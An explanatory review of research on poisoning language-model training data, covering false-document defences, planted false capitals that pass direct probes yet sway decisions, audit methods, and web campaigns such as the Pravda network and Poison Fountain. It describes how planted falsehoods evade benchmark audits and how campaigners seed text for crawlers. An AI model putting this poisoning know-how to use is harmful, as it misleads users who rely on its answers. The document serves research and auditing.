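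True statements left in the false papers could explain why scores rose. O'Brien and colleagues write that incorrect information can't, in theory, teach correct facts "if done correctly", but that depends on how much of each paper the teacher model made false, which they don't report. The weakly corrupted papers had to look normal to a non-expert, so they probably kept more true statements than the strongly corrupted ones. If true content caused the rise, the weak version should have raised scores more. The researchers describe the results of the two versions together, and with only one model for each, a small difference would be weak evidence anyway.

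In a separate experiment that bears on this indirectly, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that their filter had removed, choosing those that the classifier rated most relevant (*Deep Ignorance*, 2026 conference version). These documents restored less knowledge than the same amount of text from the scientific papers, especially on the cloze test. Text on the right subject evidently isn't enough to restore most of the specific knowledge, but it might be enough to produce a small rise in scores.

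### What the multiple-choice test rewards

The researchers attribute the rise to the false papers making the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests. The full set of questions does have shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three models shown only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. On the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, the strong-filter model scored 49%, although it had presumably learned little about the subject.

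Removing those questions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The published figures imply that the three models could still answer between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 correctly without being given the question. The strong-filter model's 35% is barely higher, so its score may reflect very little knowledge.

Practice with the multiple-choice format is a less likely cause. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on almost 99,000 general multiple-choice documents, scores on the stricter biology test rose by only about two points, both with and without filtering. The rewritten papers were not exams, so they would have given the models even less practice.

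O'Brien and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, the false documents were more likely to raise than lower scores on evaluations other than multiple choice, including cloze tests. A cloze test never shows the model the options together, so shortcuts that depend on comparing them can't explain a rise there. This favours the explanation that the model learned real vocabulary and context from the documents, although it might also pick a cloze answer simply because the wording sounds more like a biology paper. The one apparent benefit, slower relearning, appeared on multiple choice, which offers more opportunities for shortcuts.

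### Incompetent answers to harmful requests

O'Brien and colleagues tested a second defence based on false text, which also failed. They took two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from another team, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They trained both on answers written by Claude that complied with harmful requests but were useless. A judge scored the models' answers to 250 new requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on both whether the models tried to comply and whether they succeeded.

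| Test | Ordinary model | With useless answers | Filtered model | With useless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Without an attack, the filtered model's score rose from 0.00 to 0.27. The judge gave credit for trying to comply, so some of this rise may reflect the intended behaviour rather than useful help. The training made the ordinary model much more resistant to one attack, but it protected neither model after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

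Incoherence is a less natural explanation here, because useless answers to unrelated requests don't need to agree with each other. The training may have taught the models to attempt requests they would otherwise have refused.

### Other attempts to unlearn through false text

False text has a longer history in unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. *Behemoth* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Eldan and Russinovich made a model forget most of what it knew about Harry Potter by fine-tuning it on text that replaced the correct information. Their model already knew the subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues started with filtered data. But a model that seems to have forgotten something in ordinary use may still hold the knowledge. *Behemoth* also cites an analysis that found that fine-tuning for unlearning often only suppresses the output in a model's last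 layer.

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests methods that train a model to give false answers about whatever it should forget. These methods caused conflicts in the model's knowledge and significantly more made-up answers on unrelated tasks. Similarly, Sutradhar and Roger found that training on one false fact made models more likely to accept unrelated made-up claims. Developers would therefore have to check a model's accuracy on other subjects, even if the false answers suppressed the dangerous knowledge.

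*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) comes closer to testing coherence. It uses 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome, and compares two kinds of false training data. One contains instructions to answer as if a false outcome were true, while the other describes the alternative world and its consequences. The two kinds caused different degrees of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. This suggests that how a falsehood is presented affects the side effects of training on it, but the study did not measure unlearning or resistance to relearning. The two kinds of data also differ in more than coherence, because only the first includes an instruction never to acknowledge that the answer is false.

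### An experiment that would decide

A better test would use a harmless subject such as baking. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) is a starting point, since it also uses synthetic documents to teach models false baking tips.

The researchers would filter baking out of a model's training data, then choose perhaps ten facts and add 4,000 false documents about each. In one set, every document would follow a shared description of the false answers and their consequences. In the other, the teacher model would falsify the same facts separately in each document. Each fact would have the same number of documents, so that the effect of too little text would not be mistaken for the effect of incoherence. Two more models would serve as controls, one with no added documents and one with documents that use baking vocabulary but don't state any of the tested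 facts.

Each model would answer open, multiple-choice and cloze questions. A language model judge would label each open answer as true, matching the planted falsehood, or wrong in some other way. The researchers would then fine-tune every model on accurate baking text and measure how much of it each model needed before answering correctly.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The errors were incoherent | Only the set with a shared description teaches its false answers and slows relearning |
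| The documents taught true vocabulary and context | The vocabulary documents also raise scores, including on open questions |
| The tests rewarded shortcuts | Multiple-choice scores rise but true answers to open questions don't |
| There were too few documents per claim | Both sets slow relearning at 4,000 documents per fact, but neither does at one or two |

More than one explanation could be correct. If incoherence prevented the benefit and vocabulary caused the rise, documents that share a description would teach the false answers but might still make the rest of the subject easier to learn. Even false answers that the model had learned well might not survive fine-tuning, because the accurate text would come last and there could be far more of it. A developer considering this defence would therefore benefit most from knowing how much accurate text it takes to restore the right answers.

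## False capitals and bushfire rumours: from the answer to the decision

A model that has learned a false answer may not use it in a task that depends on the fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested this by training models on false capitals and using the models' answers to play a guessing game. The models nearly always preferred the false capital on direct questions, but their answers seldom led to it in the game. For some facts, models passed the direct question but the game's outcome still changed, so an auditor who asks only direct questions can either overestimate the effect of the false training data or miss it.

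### The matched control

In the runs they describe most fully, Tian and Rizoiu continued pretraining two small Qwen models on short statements about capitals. The training text contained 465 true statements about each of 43 countries. For each of 11 of these countries, they added 1,000 statements naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France. A matched control received 1,000 extra true statements per country instead, in the same positions and sentence patterns. A second control repeated the truthful training with another random seed, to measure how much two truthful models disagree by chance.

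Such controls matter because narrow training can damage a model even if every statement in it is true. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B trained on true capitals answered all 12 factual questions correctly, but responded to all 768 decision prompts by repeating one passage. Without the control, a similar failure after training on false statements would look like an effect of the falsehoods.

The false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, and the models trained on each one three times. These doses were very high, so the experiment can't show how much false text it would take to affect a model trained on a web corpus.

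### One board

The game, Guess the Capital, has a board of eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The trained model never sees the board. It answers seven questions, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule turns the answers into a choice of card, so a different choice on the same board can only come from different answers.

Here is an invented board for France, with Berlin as the planted capital. The eighth card, Madrid, appears in none of the questions.

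| Question | Cities named | Answer for Paris | Answer for Berlin | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris, Rome, Lima, Tokyo | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Berlin, Rome, Cairo, Tokyo | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Paris, Berlin, Lima, Cairo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Oslo, Lima, Cairo, Tokyo | No | No | No |
| 5 | Paris, Rome, Oslo, Cairo | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Berlin, Rome, Oslo, Lima | No | Yes | No |
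| 7 | Paris, Berlin, Oslo, Tokyo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each card has its own pattern of seven answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The rule picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. If a model gets only question 1 wrong, its answers differ from the Paris pattern in one place and from every other pattern in at least three, so the rule still picks Paris. If its answers to questions 1, 2 and 5 all match the Berlin pattern, the rule picks Berlin.

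The last column shows a model whose answers match the Berlin pattern on questions 1 and 2 and the Paris pattern on the rest. Its answers differ from each of the Paris, Berlin and Cairo patterns in two places. The rule breaks the tie using the model's confidence in each answer, so it may pick Cairo, although no training text linked Cairo with France.

A model may also have a habit of answering "true". To cancel this, Tian and Rizoiu put each question twice, once with the four cities and once with the other four, and calculate the probability of a yes from both:

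$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\frac{1}{2}[\ell(S) - \ell(S^c)]}}$$

Here ℓ(S) is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" when the question names group S, and ℓ(Sᶜ) is the same difference for the other four cities. If ℓ is 3 for the group containing Paris and 1 for the other group, the model assigns "true" a higher probability than "false" both times. The formula gives 73%, which counts as a yes.

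### Repeating a capital without choosing it

For the direct probe, Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals after five sentence openings. The table gives the results for all eight models, with arrows running from truthful to false training.

| Model | Direct probes favouring the false capital | False card chosen | True card chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
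| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models favoured the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct probes, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Tian and Rizoiu use the term "audit gap" for this difference between a model's results on direct probes and its actions.

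For the smallest model, most of the drop came from changing the question. The model favoured the false capital on every direct probe and on 94.5% of boards when it picked from all eight cities. On single list questions that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for the truthful models. Combining seven answers then corrected some of the remaining errors.

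The direct probe also counts any lead for the false capital as a failure, so it doesn't show how weak the preference can be. In related runs at the same dose, the false capital's share of the two scores averaged only 61% in the smallest model and 57% in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. A model with such a weak preference could fail every probe and still act on the truth much of the time. The true statements left in the training text may have kept the preference weak, but they can't explain the whole gap between answers and decisions, because in single runs without them, correct choices became false ones only 4.2 and 1.5 points more often than chance disagreement would produce.

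The loss of accuracy in the last column is harder to interpret. In the smallest model, accuracy fell on the list questions that separated the two capitals and rose slightly on the others, which is what a planted capital should cause. In a separate run of Gemma-2-9B at a lower dose, accuracy fell on both kinds of question. The false card also made up about the same share of Gemma's wrong choices after false training (26 of 95) as after truthful training (8 of 32). Gemma may therefore have become worse at list questions in general, so its large loss of accuracy is weak evidence that it acted on the false capitals.

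### Facts that pass the probe

At half the dose, the two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, where a case is one country in one training run. An auditor would have passed these facts. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, however, training on false text changed 63 correct choices to the false capital, and 26 of these changes involved facts that had passed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 12 of 18 such changes did. When two truthful models were compared, the corresponding numbers averaged only 3 and 1.5.

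The passing facts came very close to failing. After truthful training, the smaller model gave these true capitals about 100 million times the probability of the false ones, measured per token. After false training, the true capital was only about 1.16 times as probable. For the facts that failed, the false capital was about 1.35 times as probable as the true one. Even so, the passing and failing facts changed decisions at similar rates.

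A model can also write a false capital while giving the true one a higher score. This happened in 10 of 17 false answers from one poisoned Llama model. Tian and Rizoiu never saw a true answer where the false capital scored higher. An auditor should therefore read the model's answers as well as compare probabilities.

### What correction repaired

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the poisoned models with more training. Text that left out the affected countries didn't help, and in one study the number of prompts that produced the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements restored the direct answers.

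The effect on decisions depended on whether the false statements had been added to the true ones in the training text or had replaced them. When they had been added, correction brought the direct answers back to 98.8% true, and accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. When they had replaced the true statements, the corrected Qwen2.5-1.5B models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons but chose its card on only 10.8% of boards. Random choice would give 12.5%, and control models with the same correction scored 88.4%.

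Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the answer but not the decisions built on it. However, the poisoned models still chose the true card on 81% to 94% of boards before correction, so they lost this ability during the later training on the truth. The corrected models did not return to the false capitals, choosing them on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" to about half of the list questions, whether or not "true" was correct.

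The poisoning evidently made the models fragile, since the same correction did much less harm to the controls, but nobody has identified the mechanism. The result comes from three training runs of one small model. When the researchers tried other models or kinds of fact, the control models often couldn't play the game well enough for a comparison.

### The arsonists who were not arrested

Real misinformation often combines several claims. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. According to Tian and Rizoiu, police had reported taking legal action, which included cautions, against 183 people, and charging 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts changed both the number of people accused of arson and the action police had taken against them.

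Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The appendix gives the model's size as 1.5 billion parameters, while the main text names a newer version. They trained one control on corrected versions of the posts and another on neutral text. They ran each kind of training three times, and each resulting model answered 12 questions about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson.

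The models trained on the false posts said that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The three runs varied a lot, with 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12, but each had more than any control run. The claim appeared in seven of the nine answers to requests for a public briefing.

Only seven of the 15 answers put the number of arrests at 183. Others put it at 13, 18 or 133, so an auditor who searched for 183 would have missed eight of the 15 answers.

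To find out why, the researchers wrote new passages that changed the number and the wording separately. The table converts their percentages into counts.

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, arson arrests | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people, charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people, arson arrests | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

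The models learned the arrest claim from the wording, whichever number came with it, so the story could appear without the number. The story probably appeared more often than the number because almost any summary of the fires has room for a statement about their cause, while few need an exact count. A model can also express the arrest claim in many ways, but the number counts only if it is exactly 183. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to the way people remember the gist of a story after forgetting its details, but the analogy does not explain the result.

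The false figure of 183 also faded during training. When asked how many people faced charges for deliberately lit fires, the models gave 183 in 22 of 48 answers at an early point and 3 of 48 at the end. Most of the early answers of 183 changed to 133. Tian and Rizoiu checked each answer against two thresholds, 50 and 100, as a simple stand-in for a decision. The true figure of 24 is below both thresholds, and 133 and 183 are above both, so changing from 183 to 133 did not correct the outcome. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 of 96 even as 183 became less common. The posts caused only some of these errors, because the models trained on neutral text also had 68 wrong outcomes. The researchers report the arrest claim at only one point in training, so they can't show that it faded more slowly than the number.

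### What an isolated falsehood leaves in place

A statement that names Berlin as the capital of France changes one association in the model. It doesn't mention France's currency, its president or the Eiffel Tower, so the model's knowledge of these can stay the same. The falsehood then fits badly with the facts the model has learned, just as it did with the facts in the corpus.

Tian and Rizoiu showed this by asking for the currency used in a country's capital. One model had learned from false statements that Chile's capital was Berlin. When they asked only for the currency, it answered with the Chilean peso, which it could get from the country without using the capital. But when they asked it to name the capital first, it named Berlin and then the euro.

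Across 231 questions of this kind, models that named the capital first gave an answer that fit the false city 63 times. They did so only once when they gave just the final answer, and the truthful controls never did. Only four of the questions met stricter conditions, which required the model to know every other relevant fact. The result therefore shows that a false capital can affect other answers this way, but not how often it does.

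In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and Hamada (2026) found a similar gap for methods that change a single fact in a trained model. The edited models scored up to 24% lower on the logical consequences of a new fact than on the fact itself.

Explanations can expose the same mismatch. *Layer of Truth* trained models on questions paired with plausible wrong answers, then asked them to justify those answers. One model had learned that 5 × 6 is 25 and explained that multiplying means adding 5 to itself six times, which is the right method and gives 30. Another identified the striped relative of the horse as the okapi, then correctly placed the okapi in the giraffe family. The paper calls such answers coherent false justifications, but a reader who checks the reasoning can find the error in both. Other explanations did fit the falsehood, such as the claim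 that helium has four protons.

The models in *Layer of Truth* switched from correct answers to false ones rather than simply becoming unsure. The share of answers that matched neither stayed at roughly 25% to 35% across the different ratios of false text. When half of the text was false, the models gave the planted answer 27% to 33% of the time. In one example, the model's intermediate activations favoured the cheetah over the tiger as the fastest animal through about two thirds of its layers, and only the last layers reversed this. This is consistent with the model retaining the correct knowledge but overriding it with the false answer, although the middle layers showed no such pattern on average.

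In Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth, models used their planted facts much more widely. This is probably because their training documents spelled out the consequences of each falsehood and the short statements about capitals did not, but nobody has compared the two kinds of text in the same game.

### Why broad benchmarks miss it

Training on false facts can leave general test scores almost unchanged, as it did with the medical benchmarks. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, changed one detail in otherwise true articles, such as the year Nvidia was founded. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on questions and answers about the altered articles. With 250 such examples, none of the scores on five general benchmarks fell by as much as two points, while errors on the altered details of well-known subjects rose by more than 23 points in the 8-billion-parameter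 model.

Even a question on the right subject can fail to detect a planted falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu taught Qwen3.5-9B that the spleen is on the right side of the body, and it gave that false location on all 12 of their probes. Only six of the 14,042 questions in MMLU mention the spleen. Two of those ask where it is, and the model got both right. Its total MMLU score was eight points below the original model's, but a control trained on the true location lost almost as much, so the falsehood accounted for only about 0.2 points of the drop.

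A falling benchmark score doesn't identify a false fact either. In *Layer of Truth*, poisoned models did much worse on a common-sense test, about the same on a test of truthfulness, and in one case better on formal logic.

Peng and colleagues also found that making the same change in every document did more damage than scattering changes over different details, about a third more for well-known subjects and two thirds more for obscure ones. This supports the view that models learn consistent errors more easily than random ones, though the scattered changes may simply have altered the tested detail less often.

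### Indirect questions as an audit method

An auditor can look for the mismatch with questions that don't ask for a fact directly but whose answers depend on it. The table gives example questions for a model that might have learned that Copenhagen is the capital of France.

| Kind of question | Example | Evidence that it can help |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence, with the fact named first | Name the capital of France, then the currency used there | False capitals led to false currencies |
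| Membership of a list | Is the capital of France Paris, Rome, Lima or Tokyo? | Facts that passed the direct probe still changed these answers |
| A neighbouring subject | What is the capital of Denmark? | When errors about Nvidia rose by 42 points, those about its rival AMD rose by 15 |
| An open writing task | Write a short briefing on French politics | Briefings asserted arson arrests without a prompt about arson |
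| Another language | Ask the same question in Russian | Models that had learned falsehoods in English gave vaguer answers in Russian |

The first kind is useful because the auditor can ask for the currency with and without the capital. If one answer is "the euro" and the other is "Copenhagen, the Danish krone", the auditor can see the contradiction without access to the training data. In open writing tasks, the auditor should check each claim separately, since the number in a sentence can be right when the story is wrong. The prompts should also not supply the facts. When Tian and Rizoiu included the correct legal distinctions in the prompt, the models trained on false posts made no arrest claims in 12 answers.

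A contradiction doesn't prove poisoning. The smallest truthful model in the capital game chose the wrong card on more than 40% of boards because it was bad at list questions. A developer can train a matched control or test an earlier version of the same model, but an outside auditor usually can't. Tian and Rizoiu note that anyone using such tests on unknown models would first need to measure how often the tests raise false alarms.

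The method works best on isolated falsehoods that contradict a lot of other knowledge. It would be less reliable for a model trained on documents that spell out the consequences of a false fact, because many of the model's indirect answers could agree with the falsehood. It would also find few contradictions for an invention like the Pear Lantern Fair.

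## Public campaigns to pollute AI training data

The researchers who planted false capitals chose the training text themselves, but campaigners and propagandists can only publish false text on the web and hope that AI companies collect it. Chatbots have repeated such text in several well-documented cases, but the evidence mostly suggests that they found it through live web search. None of these cases shows that a commercial model learned a planted claim in training.

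### Learned in training or found in a search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and put the pages they find in the prompt. A false page can therefore change an answer without changing the model. If the search program stops returning the page, the false answer usually goes away, but a claim that the model learned in training stays in its parameters until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

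Press reports often confuse polluting a model's training data with publishing false text that a chatbot finds by searching the web. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with the journalist first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Nobody can collect a corpus, train a model on it and release the model within a day, so despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching.

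Several other signs help to separate the two routes.

| Observation | More likely route |
|---|---|
| The chatbot repeats a claim within days of its publication | Live search |
| The answer links to the false page | Live search |
| The false answer disappears soon after someone corrects the search result | Live search |
| The chatbot repeats the claim with web search switched off | Training |
| A downloaded model repeats the claim without an internet connection | Training |

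The last two signs need a control, because a model can also generate a false claim that wasn't in its training data. The evidence that the model learned the claim from its training data is much stronger if an earlier version, trained before anyone published the claim, doesn't generate it.

### A president who died of rabies

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a summary in which Donald Trump had died of rabies. Its Search Assist feature, which writes short summaries above the search results, generated the text. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the summary also described Vice President JD Vance as dead, and cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

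The story started on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum that some reports call r/poison. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the forum began in January 2026 and has 45,000 subscribers. Members post absurd claims as if they were news, such as a ruling by American regulators that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup.

The rabies story contradicted itself and known facts. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reproduces a post that says Vance was born in 2001 and died in 2026 aged 205. The post also says Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Trump that a bite from Vance would give him superpowers, citing an article that Kennedy had written in red crayon on a restaurant's colouring sheet.

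The WKNA49 article was much more sober. The passage that Tom's Guide quotes describes the crayon article as "literature Kennedy produced during his youth" and attributes the claims to "sources familiar with the situation". The rewriting kept the false story but removed some of the clearest signs that it was a joke. Planted brand claims survived paraphrasing in much the same way in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

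There is good evidence that Search Assist found this story in a live search. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the feature generates its answers from web pages and always links to one or two of them. The false answer linked to WKNA49, appeared within three weeks of the supposed death, and disappeared after DuckDuckGo corrected the result. AdNews nevertheless writes that the language model "absorbed" the story. Tom's Guide calls the answer a hallucination, but that term normally means something a model has made up, and here the model was summarising a false page.

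A check for corroboration should have caught the error, since every news site would report a president's death. But a search program looks for pages that match the question, and newspapers don't report that the president is still alive. Search Assist would have had to infer that Trump was alive from reports of what he did after 7 June.

The forum's effect on training is unknown. Its jokes cover many unrelated subjects, so they are closer to random errors than to one consistent falsehood, and a model is less likely to learn them. Robbie Ford, a media researcher whom AdNews interviewed, thinks AI companies will accept some poisoned text from Reddit because the rest of the site is useful for learning grammar, vocabulary and jargon. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the forum because the posts are clearly satire. The satire is clear to human readers, but Search Assist did not detect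 it.

### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students where language models get their information. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The disease supposedly discolours the skin around the eyes and comes from looking at screens. She mentioned it in a few blog posts and in preprints, which no journal has reviewed, under the name of a fictional scientist at a fictional university.

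The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, including its 50 patients. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory. The papers therefore contradicted themselves, since they described a disease and also stated that it was invented.

Chatbots suggested the disease anyway. When Osmanovic Thunström described red or pink eyelids, they first suggested common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they suggested bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT may have been one of these chatbots.

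She attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl, which would mean that the models learned about the disease in training. But she recalls that they picked up the blog posts "immediately", which fits live search better. Cui and colleagues needed up to 256 articles to teach small models about Heritage Pie, even in a tiny corpus, so a few pages would probably not have taught a commercial model about bixonimania. However, larger models memorise more, and she doesn't mention any test with web search switched off in the interview. Live search is therefore the more likely explanation, but training remains possible.

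As with the Pear Lantern Fair, there were no true pages about bixonimania, so anyone who searched for the name would have found only the planted text and whatever repeated it.

A peer-reviewed paper later cited the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease more credible to the models, though she gives no measurements. It would also have weakened any check for corroboration, because the paper looked like an independent source but its only evidence was the planted text.

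### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger operation than the other two. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, describe it as a pro-Kremlin disinformation network run from Moscow. They wrote the report for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to a copy in the AI Incident Database, the network has 150 domains in dozens of languages. The copy also cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

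The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Copies of a claim on dozens of its sites will therefore match, but the many writers it copies from may contradict one another, and none of the audits measured how often they do. Anyone trying to corroborate a claim should count all 150 domains as one source at most.

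People suspect that the network targets AI systems partly because it has few human readers. The Decoder cites traffic data giving one of the sites fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, American Sunlight Project researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda so that language models will repeat it. They describe this only as the network's potential intent. The network could also be publishing millions of articles that hardly anyone reads because it is badly run.

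### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez report that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

A later audit found a much lower rate. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They ran each prompt on every chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim.

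Differences in method could explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own prompts included three widely debunked claims, which chatbots are more likely to reject, and they tested only four chatbots.

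The second audit is also small, because its 416 answers cover only 13 claims put repeatedly to four chatbots. Three of the chatbots changed their verdict on a claim in only 3–4% of repeated trials, so the repeats added little information. Gemini, the fourth, varied more, and the published percentages imply that it gave 14 of the 21 false answers.

Both teams asked about stories they knew to be false, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda. The teams tested models from early 2025, which the developers have since replaced.

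### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the cause is usually a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. A search program that finds no reliable page may return an unreliable one. Their main evidence is the kind of question that led chatbots to cite Pravda sites. The table gives the number of answers, calculated from their study design.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
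|---|---|---|
| Five specific claims taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Five very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |

Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support a false claim. About two thirds of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented it alongside conflicting reports, which could still mislead a reader.

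The pattern in the table is good evidence about why search programs returned the Pravda pages, but it doesn't show what the network was trying to do, because a deliberate campaign would also get its best results where it had the least competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. That counts against careful targeting, but someone who wanted to influence chatbots could also publish everything available and let some of it land in data voids by chance.

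The citations also leave most of the false answers unexplained, since at least 17 of the 21 did not use a Pravda link as support. Copilot gave nearly all the answers with Pravda links, while Gemini gave most of the false answers. Gemini might have found the claims on other websites, learned them in training or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none made up web addresses. But chatbots could support the same claims because they found the same pages or because they trained on the same text, so their agreement doesn't show whether the claims came from search or training.

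Lawfare describes how the two explanations can apply to different answers. Some falsehoods spread from one fringe site to another until they appear in ordinary search results, and chatbots repeat them even though nobody was targeting chatbots. Others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Ferentinos and colleagues add that false text in a data void can reach a model through its training data as well as through live search.

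The evidence that the Pravda network has affected chatbots through their training data is very weak. NewsGuard accuses the network of infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, which points to search rather than training. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B and found no trace of the network's text. An audit that ran the same questions with search on and off would be far more informative than another estimate of how often ordinary chatbots repeat the network's claims.

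Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show warnings when a query has few reliable results and pass those warnings on to chatbots. They also recommend more support for journalism and research on neglected subjects. Both measures would help whether a falsehood was planted or accidental, so developers can act before anyone settles the question of intent. However, reporters can't cover every neglected subject in advance.

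### Faulty code for crawlers

Poison Fountain's organisers openly say that they want to damage AI models in training. Soon after the project began in January 2026, the technology news site Futurism reported that it offers website owners links to faulty material, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The organisers are anonymous, but one told The Register, another news site, that the members work for major American AI companies. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) also attributes the project to people who work in AI development, but neither account names anyone who could confirm this.

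The material is computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. A program with a logic error runs but does the wrong thing, such as dividing by the wrong number when it calculates an average. These errors share no single claim that a model could learn and repeat. If they are as varied as the description suggests, they are closer to the random errors in Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, where the larger models gave correct solutions some advantage. Nobody has tested whether this carries over to code. The 250-document result was for backdoors, so it doesn't apply here.

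Model developers can check code more reliably than most prose, because they can run a program and see whether it gives the right result. This works only when they know what the program should do, and much of the code on the web comes without tests or a clear description. Honest programmers also write bugs, so removing every faulty program would discard a lot of useful text.

Futurism wrote that it was not yet clear how many website owners would take part or whether AI companies could easily remove the code. It gave no evidence that any model had trained on the code or become worse at programming.

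### Reasons for sabotage, and who it could hurt

Poison Fountain's organisers describe machine intelligence as a threat to the human species. Their spokesperson told The Register that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons". The organisers don't expect regulation to be enough, so they want to make the models less useful.

Other campaigners have narrower aims. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes campaigners who hope unreliable models will discourage companies from taking creative work for training or building ever larger systems. Tom's Guide presents r/poisonai as an attempt to show how easily AI systems treat false information as fact, which the rabies story and bixonimania both showed.

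The main objection to these campaigns is that people who rely on the models' answers would suffer first. A programmer could copy a bug into a payment system, or a patient could worry about an invented disease and overlook a real infection. Users might have no warning, since the harm in Alber and colleagues' poisoned models did not show up in the models' exam scores.

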